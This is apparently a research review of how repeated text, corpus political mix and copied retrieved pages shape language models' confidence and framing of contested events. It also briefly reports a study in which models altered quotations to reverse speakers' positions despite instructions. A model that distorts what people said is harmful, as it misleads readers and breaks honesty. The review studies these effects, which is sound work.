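All the repeated facts were true, so the experiment does not show a model becoming surer of a falsehood. Unlike ECE, its measure of miscalibration compares the model's probability for a statement with how often the statement occurs in the population the researchers sampled, so a model can score badly just by producing some true facts too often. Repeating a false biography might well have the same effect on its probability, but Miao and Kearns did not test this.

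Researchers also varied how much of the data they repeated in simpler models that count pairs of words. Counting about 6% of the examples twice raised miscalibration substantially, but counting all of them twice had no effect, because every statement kept its share of the data. This suggests that copying political text distorts token probabilities when one side's text is copied more than the other's, but has little effect when both are copied equally.

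### Fame and stated confidence

Models' stated confidence also seems to depend partly on how well known a subject is. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight models on 200 questions, half about entities with very many Wikipedia page views and half about entities with very few. Each prompt included a document with a wrong answer, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For most of the models, the study compared these ratings with the entity's fame and with whether the model had answered correctly before seeing the document.

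| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Stated confidence correlated more strongly with fame than with knowledge in GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini, and about equally with both in Claude and DeepSeek. The two columns use different kinds of correlation, so small differences between them mean little.

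Models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones, but within each group their confidence did not rise gradually with fame. Among the obscure entities, stated confidence had a correlation of −0.005 with fame and a weak but detectable correlation of 0.134 with knowing the fact. If each repetition added a little to stated confidence, one would expect confidence to rise with fame within the groups too. A five-point scale might hide a small rise, however, and 91% of Gemini's ratings were 5. Fame was also measured by page views, which reflect interest in an entity rather than how often a particular claim about it appears in the training text.

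A model's stated confidence may depend more on text about confidence than on text about the subject. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) retrieved two sets of training documents for each question, one resembling the question and its answer and the other resembling the request for a confidence rating. They compared gradients to estimate which documents had more influence on the rating. In OLMo 2 7B, the documents about the subject had more influence 1.42 times as often as the other set did. In the 13B version, that ratio was only 0.78, and many of the influential documents were related to the question only through words such as "confidence".

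Copies of a political claim should have little effect on a rating that a model produces in this way. But the ratios hardly changed, falling to 1.41 and 0.75, when Xia and colleagues left the rating out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the ratios are weak evidence about the rating.

### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reward preferred answers, tends to make the model overconfident, which makes any effect of repetition harder to isolate. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities before and after post-training in three model families, and found that the post-trained models were worse calibrated on trivia questions in all three. OLMo 2's developers publish versions from several stages of post-training, and every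 stage made calibration worse.

To correct this, Tan and colleagues let the post-trained model write an answer, then measure confidence using the original model's token probabilities for the same words. For Qwen2.5 7B, this cut ECE from 0.34 to 0.11 on one set of trivia questions. On SQuAD, which is harder for these models, it cut ECE from 0.60 to 0.32, which is still high. The method can undo some of the miscalibration caused by post-training, but it would not remove any effect of repetition, because the original model was trained on the same repeated text.

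In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of instruction training from that of the chat format. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions and measured the token probabilities of all four options. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Presenting the question as a chat added another 0.027. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, ECE followed the same pattern but was higher. Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.17 before instruction training and 0.41 as a chat model.

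The same researchers placed identical answers in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were more confident in answers in their own turn, by an average of 16 percentage points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal labels such as "high". The models had not chosen these answers, since the researchers inserted every option, including the wrong ones. If copied text leads a model to give a false figure and a user then asks whether it is sure, the model may express more confidence because the figure is in its own turn, in addition to any effect of the copies.

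The way developers measure progress may be part of the problem. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, so a model can raise its score by guessing.

Fine-tuning for a particular task has less predictable results. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 ways of scoring confidence in six models on translation, question answering and mathematics. Of the 216 combinations, 112 got worse after fine-tuning and 104 got better. The study measured how well the scores ranked good outputs above bad ones, so a model could do well on this measure and still be overconfident. Scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident. They also depended on how closely an output resembled the training text, regardless of the output's quality. Before fine-tuning, one model gave the correct answer that lightning can strike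 twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the opposite answer with a score of 0.70.

### Errors that a model makes consistently

Developers can also train models to estimate their own accuracy, but this may fail for the kind of error that repetition would cause. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models this way. They obtained the estimates from the models' internal vectors, not from token probabilities or stated confidence. On topics held out of training, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04.

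On medical and general science questions, however, the estimates followed the consistency of the answers more closely than their accuracy. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it chooses all of them equally often. Many of the largest overestimates were for questions on which a model reliably chose the same wrong option.

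Suppose a question offers four death tolls and a model gives the true one a probability of 0.20. If the remaining 0.80 is spread evenly over the three false figures, consistency is 0.005. If it all goes to one false figure, consistency is 0.64. A model that estimates its accuracy from consistency would have low confidence in the first case and too much in the second, although it has the same 0.20 chance of being right in both. State-coordinated media that give one false figure everywhere would produce the second pattern.

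In arithmetic, the estimates followed accuracy almost perfectly, even on types of calculation held out of training. But Yax and colleagues find that this ability is limited to questions close to the training data. Developers might therefore be able to correct overconfidence about a known propaganda claim, but the correction might not extend to claims they hadn't anticipated.

### Confidence in political claims

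No known study measures a model's calibration on contested events before and after exposure to repeated text. In the closest experiments, Tian and Rizoiu counted false assertions about arson arrests, and Churina and colleagues recorded which of two answers a model preferred on uncontroversial facts.

Some audits use hedging to measure a model's confidence. In one from *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), software counts hedging words in answers to disputed questions, such as what caused the Bronze Age collapse. The audit classifies a model as overconfident on a topic if significantly more than a third of its answers contain no hedge. But counting hedges does not show whether the model hedges the claims that are uncertain. An answer could hedge about a well-documented death toll, state a disputed cause as fact, and still count as hedged.

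Confident wording is also a less reliable sign of a correct answer in some languages than in others. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English. The questions tested general knowledge, and the gap may only mean that the model knows less in Mandarin. Still, readers of Chinese would have more reason to discount a confident tone, and they are also more likely to get answers favourable to the Chinese government.

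### How to test it directly

The invented events proposed earlier for testing belief could also be used to test calibration, provided the official account was sometimes right. If it were always false, a model could score well by always rejecting it.

For each event, researchers could pick one of two death tolls at random as the true one. They would then generate an official report and several independent ones, each with a 75% chance of giving the true figure, and vary the number of copies of the official report separately from the number of independent reports. Suppose the official report gives figure A and two independent reports give B. Each report triples the odds of its figure, so the odds are nine to three in favour of B. B is therefore right in 75% of such events, however often websites copy the official report.

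| Copies of the official report | Preferred figure | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| 8 | A | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 64 | A | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

A model unaffected by the copies would give B a confidence of 0.75 in every row. The corpus should include other events for which a later inquiry established the true figure, so that the models have a fair chance of learning how reliable the sources are. In some runs, the researchers should copy an independent report instead of the official one, to separate the effect of copying from that of official style. With 400 events in each row, an accuracy of 25% would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

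When answers are numbers, the token probability measured for "2" can include that of "20". *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training models on invented sums. The software prevents this overlap by adding an end marker to each possible answer, and it scores every model on the same list of answers. The researchers would ask for stated confidence in a separate prompt, presenting the answer once as the model's own and once as the user's. They should measure token probabilities and stated confidence both before and after instruction training. If copies raised the token probabilities but not the stated confidence, users would see no sign of the added certainty, though they might still see the false figure more often.

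Tests with invented events would show whether the mechanism exists, but not how much it matters for existing models. To measure that, researchers could divide accounts of real events into smaller claims and score only those that records have since confirmed or refuted. In the bushfire case, they could score claims about how many people were charged with lighting fires, but not claims about how much blame arsonists deserved for the disaster. They would pair widely repeated claims that proved false with equally repeated ones that proved true, and add similar claims that few sites published.

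The claims should also be equally difficult, because models are overconfident on hard questions even without repetition. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death to within a year, the average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance of success was 9.6%. On easier versions of the task, the models tended to be underconfident. If the repeated claims were harder, overconfidence caused by their difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of repetition.

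For unsettled claims, expert judgement is a possible substitute. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well models could predict experts' confidence in statements about the climate. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the experts' label for 48.7% of the statements without search and 89.3% with it, though the search may have found the published labels. Political disputes rarely have experts whom all sides accept, so a mismatch with expert labels would be weaker evidence of overconfidence than an error on a settled claim.

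## Does the political mix of training text decide the framing of contested events?

Experiments on single claims, such as a wrong death toll, are a poor guide to framing, because two accounts can agree on the facts and still frame an event differently.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) includes two answers by GPT-5 on whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. The researchers asked the plain question first, then put a short counterargument before it to get the second answer.

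| | Plain question | After a counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Was democracy the main cause? | Yes, it was "the primary driver" | No, it was "a prominent banner" |
| Role of economic grievances | They "broadened participation" | With police brutality and humiliation, they drove the uprisings |
| Slogans | "freedom", "dignity", "the people want the fall of the regime" | "bread, freedom, social justice" |
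| Person named | None | Mohamed Bouazizi, who set himself on fire in Tunisia |

Both answers mention unemployment, corruption and dignity, and a historian could defend either. The model's parameters were the same both times, so its training must have supplied material for both accounts. The political mix of the training text might still decide which account the model gives when the question favours neither. This matters because users may mistake a model's causal claim for a summary of the evidence when it partly reflects assumptions absorbed in training, as *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out for economic questions.

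Researchers seldom compare the framing of answers in detail. Most measure stance, meaning whether an answer supports a position, opposes it or stays neutral. Stance is easier to count than framing, but two answers with the same stance can blame different people or use different terms. Measuring stance also provides no evidence about calibration.

### What open corpora contain

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training text of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from the main OLMo 3 corpus and 200,000 from most of the others, leaving out collections of code and mathematics and removing non-English documents. Two language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. The neutral group includes both centrist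 texts and those with no political content.

| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example instructions and answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
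| Pairs of better and worse answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents predominate in both pretraining and post-training text. Political material makes up a smaller share of post-training text, on average 2.5% compared with 5.4% of pretraining text, but it is more one-sided.

The exact ratios are less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. On American news articles labelled by people, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance could be larger. But about 94% of the Dolma 3 sample is neutral, and if the classifier wrongly labelled one in a hundred of those documents as left-leaning, they would make up about a quarter of the 3.84% labelled left-leaning. Ceron and colleagues also looked up the known leanings of the news outlets in three of the corpora, without using the classifier,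 and found an imbalance in the same direction.

An overall ratio is also a poor guide to any one dispute. The left-leaning documents often concerned minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while the right-leaning ones dealt more with taxation, markets, Christianity, gun laws and the legal side of abortion. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), a study of 15 topics in the C4 corpus, found a similar division, with text about gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion leaning strongly left and text about economic topics fairly balanced.

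In the C4 study, language models scored the documents while playing readers with different political views, and their scores could differ widely. OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary by an AI consultancy, describes an editorial on tax reform. A simulated left-wing reader who opposed tax increases scored it −0.8, meaning strongly against them, while a simulated right-wing reader who supported them scored it 0.5. Any measure of a corpus's political lean therefore depends partly on which person or model scores the text.

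These counts treat each surviving copy as a separate document, so they can't show whether the imbalance comes from many authors or from a few whose work other sites copied.

### What a correlation with the corpus can show

Ceron and colleagues went on to compare the corpora with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as stricter limits on migration. For each issue, they computed the stance of the training text as

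(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each.

Across seven pairings of a model with its training text, the correlation between their stances averaged 0.88, where 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly. For Pythia it was 0.66, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The base version of OLMo 3 already reached 0.92 with Dolma 3, before any post-training.

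Each of these correlations is based on only eight points, and the confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The measure also ignores the overall level of support, so a high correlation is not evidence of frequency matching. Suppose a corpus has stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model has stances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, although the model is far more one-sided than its corpus. It would also be 1 if the model's stances were −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, even though the model would then oppose everything the corpus supported.

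A strong correlation between a model's stances and those of a pretraining corpus does not show that the model learned its stances from that corpus. The four pretraining corpora have such similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's stances could correlate strongly with those of a corpus it was not trained on.

This seems to happen in practice. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, including one on whether states could ban religious gatherings during the pandemic. They searched five corpora by keyword for documents about the cases and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision. The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated with the views in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, at 0.63 and 0.57, and did not correlate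 significantly with the opinions of Americans in a survey. But GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, and BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with the corpora most similar to its training data.

The models and the corpora may resemble each other because both reflect the English-language web in general. The rating method could also contribute, since a language model rated the documents and its own leanings may have affected the ratings. Its ratings of 80 documents had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, so some bias of this kind is possible. Small samples add to the uncertainty. According to OwnYourAI, the C4 study found a correlation of 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, and with 15 topics the second is not statistically significant.

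These results give some support to the idea that a corpus shapes a model's politics, since a correlation near zero would have been evidence against it. To show cause, researchers have to change the text. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which further pretraining on partisan news and social media shifted the political leanings of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Experiments by Waight and colleagues with state news and by Graf and colleagues with brand claims also support a causal effect. All of these experiments concentrated the added text on one side or subject, so they don't show how much of a commercial model's slant comes from the ordinary mix of its corpus.

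Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, came closer to studying framing by measuring which parties' texts are easiest for language models to predict. They computed the probabilities that ten models gave to party manifestos and parliamentary speeches. In one comparison, they ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how predictable their manifestos were, giving 4 points to the most predictable and 0 to the least. Equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8.

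In Portugal, the models predicted texts from both the radical left Bloco de Esquerda and the far-right Chega less accurately than texts from the centre-left Socialist Party, so the pattern is not simply one of left against right. Unusual vocabulary could account for some of the difference, and a model can predict a party's language well without adopting it in answer to a neutral question. Still, a model is less likely to produce a nationalist description of an event unprompted if it assigns that description a lower probability.

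### The terms and assumptions in a question

The wording of a question can lead a model to draw on one part of its training text, whatever the political mix of the whole. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models and ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that asked the same thing in the terms of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and rated each answer on a five-point scale of support.

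Every model leaned towards the side whose terms the question used. The average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points. It was largest for the war in Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01) and smallest for immigration (0.28).

In some pairs, changing the terms moved the model from one side of the issue to the other. The seven open-weight models switched sides in 24.0% of pairs when they chose from five options and in 9.8% when they answered freely. The 9.8% figure is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model scored the answers. The three closed models switched less often, in 7.3% of pairs with multiple choice and 1.2% with free answers, and GPT-6 Luna accounted for nearly all of their multiple-choice reversals. Competing terms are seldom exact synonyms, so some of the shift may be a reasonable response to what a term implies.

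Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also built assumptions into the questions. One version might mention the pressure that immigration puts on public services, and another its contribution to economic growth. This produced a larger average gap of 1.14 points, but the multiple-choice part of that figure is hard to interpret. A model that agrees with both statements might choose 4 out of 5 each time. The researchers reverse the scale for the statement against immigration, so that 4 becomes a 2. The model then shows a gap of two points, although it may only be accepting two compatible facts. This problem does not arise in the same way in free answers, but there a model may still be discussing the assumption it was given instead of changing its position.

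The user's stated politics had a comparable effect. Answers to the same question differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, depending on whether a short biography identified the user as liberal or conservative. The user's age, race, gender and education made little difference.

These results suggest that repeated political text could also affect answers by changing how people word their questions. If hundreds of sites repeat a government's name for a territory or a military operation, people may start using it in their questions. The model would then tend to answer from that government's point of view, even if the repeated text had contributed little to its training.

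Slanted framing can also lead to plain errors. *Fair or Framed?* found that models writing news articles from a collection of people's opinions altered 33% to 38% of the quotations so that supporters of a position appeared to oppose it, or the reverse. They did so despite explicit instructions not to distort what people had said.

### Territorial disputes in two languages

The corpus studies all concern English text, and a left-right scale is of little use for a dispute between two states over an island. Researchers have mostly studied such disputes by comparing models' answers in different languages, assuming that web text in each language favours the side that speaks it.

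Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 issues, wording each question three ways and taking the majority answer. They then tried an opposing argument, arguments from both sides, a reversed question and, where the issue allowed, a translation into the languages of the countries involved.

| Dispute | Side chosen by the nine models in English | Models that changed under at least one method |
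|---|---|---|
| Kashmir | India 8, unclear 1 | 8 |
| Aegean islands | Greece 9 | 7 |
| Kuril islands | Japan 7, Russia 2 | 5 |
| South China Sea | Against China's position 8, for it 1 | 4 |
| Crimea | Ukraine 8, Russia 1 | 2 |

GPT-4o-mini favored Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Türkiye's when asked in Turkish. Seven models answered translated versions of the same questions, and on issues between countries with different languages, their answers reversed from one language to the other in 36.7% of cases.

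Alali and colleagues call translation the most effective of their methods, but the margin is small. Across the seven models, translation changed 30 answers and an opposing argument changed 27. Some of these changes may be noise. On Kashmir, most of the models that favoured India picked another answer for at least one of the three English wordings, so their preference was unstable even without translation.

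Other answers stayed the same under every method. Every model described the Palestinians as oppressed and the 2017 blockade of Qatar by four Arab states as unjustified. Even in Russian, all seven of the models tested sided with Ukraine over the 2022 invasion. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, found a similar tendency when they showed nine models posts by politicians from 23 countries, translated into English where necessary. Most of the models supported posts from Ukrainian parties and opposed those from Russia's ruling party.

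If models always gave the account that dominates in the language of the question, one would expect more of their answers in Russian to favour Russia. Perhaps Russian text on the web is more divided about the war than Turkish text is about the Aegean. Developers may also have paid more attention to the war. Alali and colleagues did not examine training text, so their results fit either explanation.

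The pattern also depends on the subject. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) gave American and Chinese models 36,000 writing tasks on 60 political issues, in English and Chinese. On issues concerning China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the prompt's language had more influence than the developer's country. On American government and foreign policy, the developer's country was the better predictor. The first result agrees with the Chinese and 37-country audits by Waight and colleagues, but the second is hard to explain by the language of the training text alone.

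### Whether post-training sets the framing

Developers might shape a model's framing more than the web does. In English, DeepSeek's model supported Chinese policy on Tibet and the South China Sea, which most of the other models opposed. None of the methods changed its position on those two issues, though two of them did on Xinjiang. Models from American developers also differ in their political leanings. On a scale from −100 for conservative to 100 for liberal, *PoliticsBench* (2026) places seven of eight models between 19 and 39, while Grok's average of −7.81 is not significantly different from zero. But the companies do not publish their pretraining text, so these comparisons cannot separate the effects of post-training from differences in that text.

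A developer can also introduce a slant by accident. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score possible answers so that a chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones. They took four sets of true and false statements, removed the few political ones, and trained models of three sizes on each set. In 11 of the 12 cases, the reward model gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics.

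The preference was strongest for climate, energy and labour unions, and it reversed for taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues could not fully explain it, but they suggest that a model may have learned during pretraining which topics are politically charged. If so, the association came from the pretraining text, and training for truthfulness made it affect the scores.

More recently, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked open models from one training stage to the next in *Value Drifts*. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and trained separate copies of each on two sets of example instructions. These were WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Waight and colleagues also used, and Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. They asked the models questions such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the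 answers.

Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only one point, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15. Both copies started from the same base model, so pretraining cannot explain the difference. The probability of a neutral answer was already close to its peak after about 9% of the training steps.

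The next stage, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed models' positions much less, because both answers in a pair tended to take the same stance. But one training method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. This stage could also reshape a model's positions when the researchers built pairs with clearly opposed stances.

Ceron and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on the eight policy issues. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which base models were fairly neutral and moved to the left with instruction training. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured political lean. Base models often fail to answer the question at all, which makes any lean look weak. Forced-choice questionnaires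 also measure which side a model prefers, while free answers show whether it takes a side at all. The training corpus could determine which side a model prefers, and post-training could determine how readily it expresses that preference.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 sentence openings. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan, would "be a disaster for the American people". Its political slant changed to match the one each opening suggested. The chat version described the proposals neutrally or listed arguments for and against.

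Tam also measured where each prompt fell along a direction inside the model that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The scores spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the chat version. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because Tam derived the direction from the chat version, which makes the base model's scores hard to interpret. But in earlier work on the chat version, pushing the model along this direction made its text more partisan, so post-training had evidently not removed what the model had learned about partisan language. The results of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that an ordinary user can bring some of that language back by using one side's terms or mentioning their own politics.

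Post-training can probably change the framing a model learned from its training text only for disputes that the post-training examples cover or resemble. Developers have more reason to include American abortion policy than the Aegean islands. This would fit with GPT-4o-mini taking different sides in Greek and Turkish, and with Lim and Röttger's finding that the developer's country matters most on American subjects. If this is right, the political mix of the training text, including any copied official accounts, has the most influence on framing in disputes that developers have not addressed.

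## Do models count copies in retrieved text as separate evidence?

When a chatbot searches the web before answering, several of the pages it retrieves may be copies of one text. Suppose a search about a street clash returns five pages. Four are versions of a ministry's press release that puts the death toll at 12, and the fifth is a reporter's own count of 40. If each original account makes its figure four times as likely as the other, the press release and the reporter's count cancel out, and the odds are even. A model that treated every page as a separate report would put the odds at 64 to one for the ministry's figure, a probability of 0.98.

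Such copies are common. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. During training, copies are usually scattered through the corpus, and no step compares them. In a prompt they appear together, so a model could notice the shared wording, or a program could merge the copies before the model answers.

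### Source preferences and one extra copy

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented facts and invented sources, so that nothing the models had learned in training could settle the question. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, events and other subjects. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The prompt attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The researchers measured source preference as

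preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources),

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A. They showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position.

All 13 models (open-weight, with 3 to 72 billion parameters) preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred both governments and newspapers to private persons and social media users. In the overall ranking, governments came first and newspapers second. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) similarly found that 18 open models of up to 30 billion parameters accepted false claims more readily from a cited authority than from someone's brother. In the example of the five pages, a model with such a preference would favour the ministry's figure before anyone had copied it.

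Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against two identical tables from social media. The extra copy made every model prefer the social media claim. Preferences shifted by an average of 33.9 percentage points when the two tables came from different users, and by 30.0 points when both came from the same user, although the second table then added no new source. When a single table named both users, preferences shifted by only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government claim. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

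Instructing models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating a social media claim from 33.2 points to 7.2. Before the training, this model preferred the government to social media by only 3.4 points, so one copy easily outweighed that preference. The researchers tested the training only on this small model. Because the repeated tables were always identical, the result doesn't show how the trained model would treat two reports that reached the same figure independently.

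### Reworded copies and repeated posts

Newspapers often reword a press release, and rewording does not seem to weaken the effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected web pages on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Four models (the largest open one has 70 billion parameters) first answered without any pages, then received up to ten that opposed their answer. Pages from different sites changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single page changed it in 70% to 77%. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and they may have been clearer than the average web page, which could explain some of the difference.

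Repetition mattered less when the prompt already contained one page on each side. The models changed their answers less often, and Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different pages than to paraphrases, though smaller models did not always do so. This setup is closer to the five-page example, where the reporter's count contradicts the ministry.

Bouleimen and colleagues tested whether repetition makes a statement seem truer or only more agreeable. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts each, and one statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the difference in ratings between repeated and new statements.

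| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma clearly showed an illusory truth effect, but its importance and sentiment ratings rose by more than half as much as its truth ratings, so general familiarity probably explains part of the increase in truth ratings. Qwen's ratings rose on every scale, which suggests that repetition made the statements more appealing in general. Llama's truth ratings rose only slightly, and GPT-5-nano's did not change significantly. All four models are small, and no post contradicted the repeated one, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a larger model would weigh conflicting pages.

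### Recognising a source and using that knowledge

A model can identify the more reliable source and still rely on a less reliable one. *The SMeL Test* gave models invented documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction, each labelled with a web address. When asked directly, every model identified which sources were more reliable, but none consistently favored those sources when using the documents.

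In the hardest task, the only relevant document was an unreliable one, such as a short story that mentions a government agency's budget. The prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if unsure, but all of them gave the unreliable answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time. When a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, the models did much better, especially the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Performance generally fell with pairs of real news articles, whose styles are more alike. A republished press release also looks like news, so it is probably one of the harder cases. The test did not repeat any source, and its models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

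Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found the same gap when several medical papers came from one clinical trial. They showed GPT-5.5 a first paper and two later ones, and asked which of the later ones reported a different trial. For each of three medical claims, it answered correctly in all ten attempts. When asked in separate conversations to judge the combined evidence, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts for each claim. The attempts repeat the same questions, so the result is based on three cases.

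### Telling the model that reports share a source

A general request for balance has little effect. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 32B 100 questions and gave them pages that disagreed on the answers. About half the claims in the models' answers were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Prompts that asked for a balanced answer changed this share by at most two percentage points.

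Metales and colleagues tried a more specific hint. They asked four models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true, and varied the reports in the prompt. The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as the false ones, since they could not tell which were true. Three copies of a report should therefore have persuaded them no more than one.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
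|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

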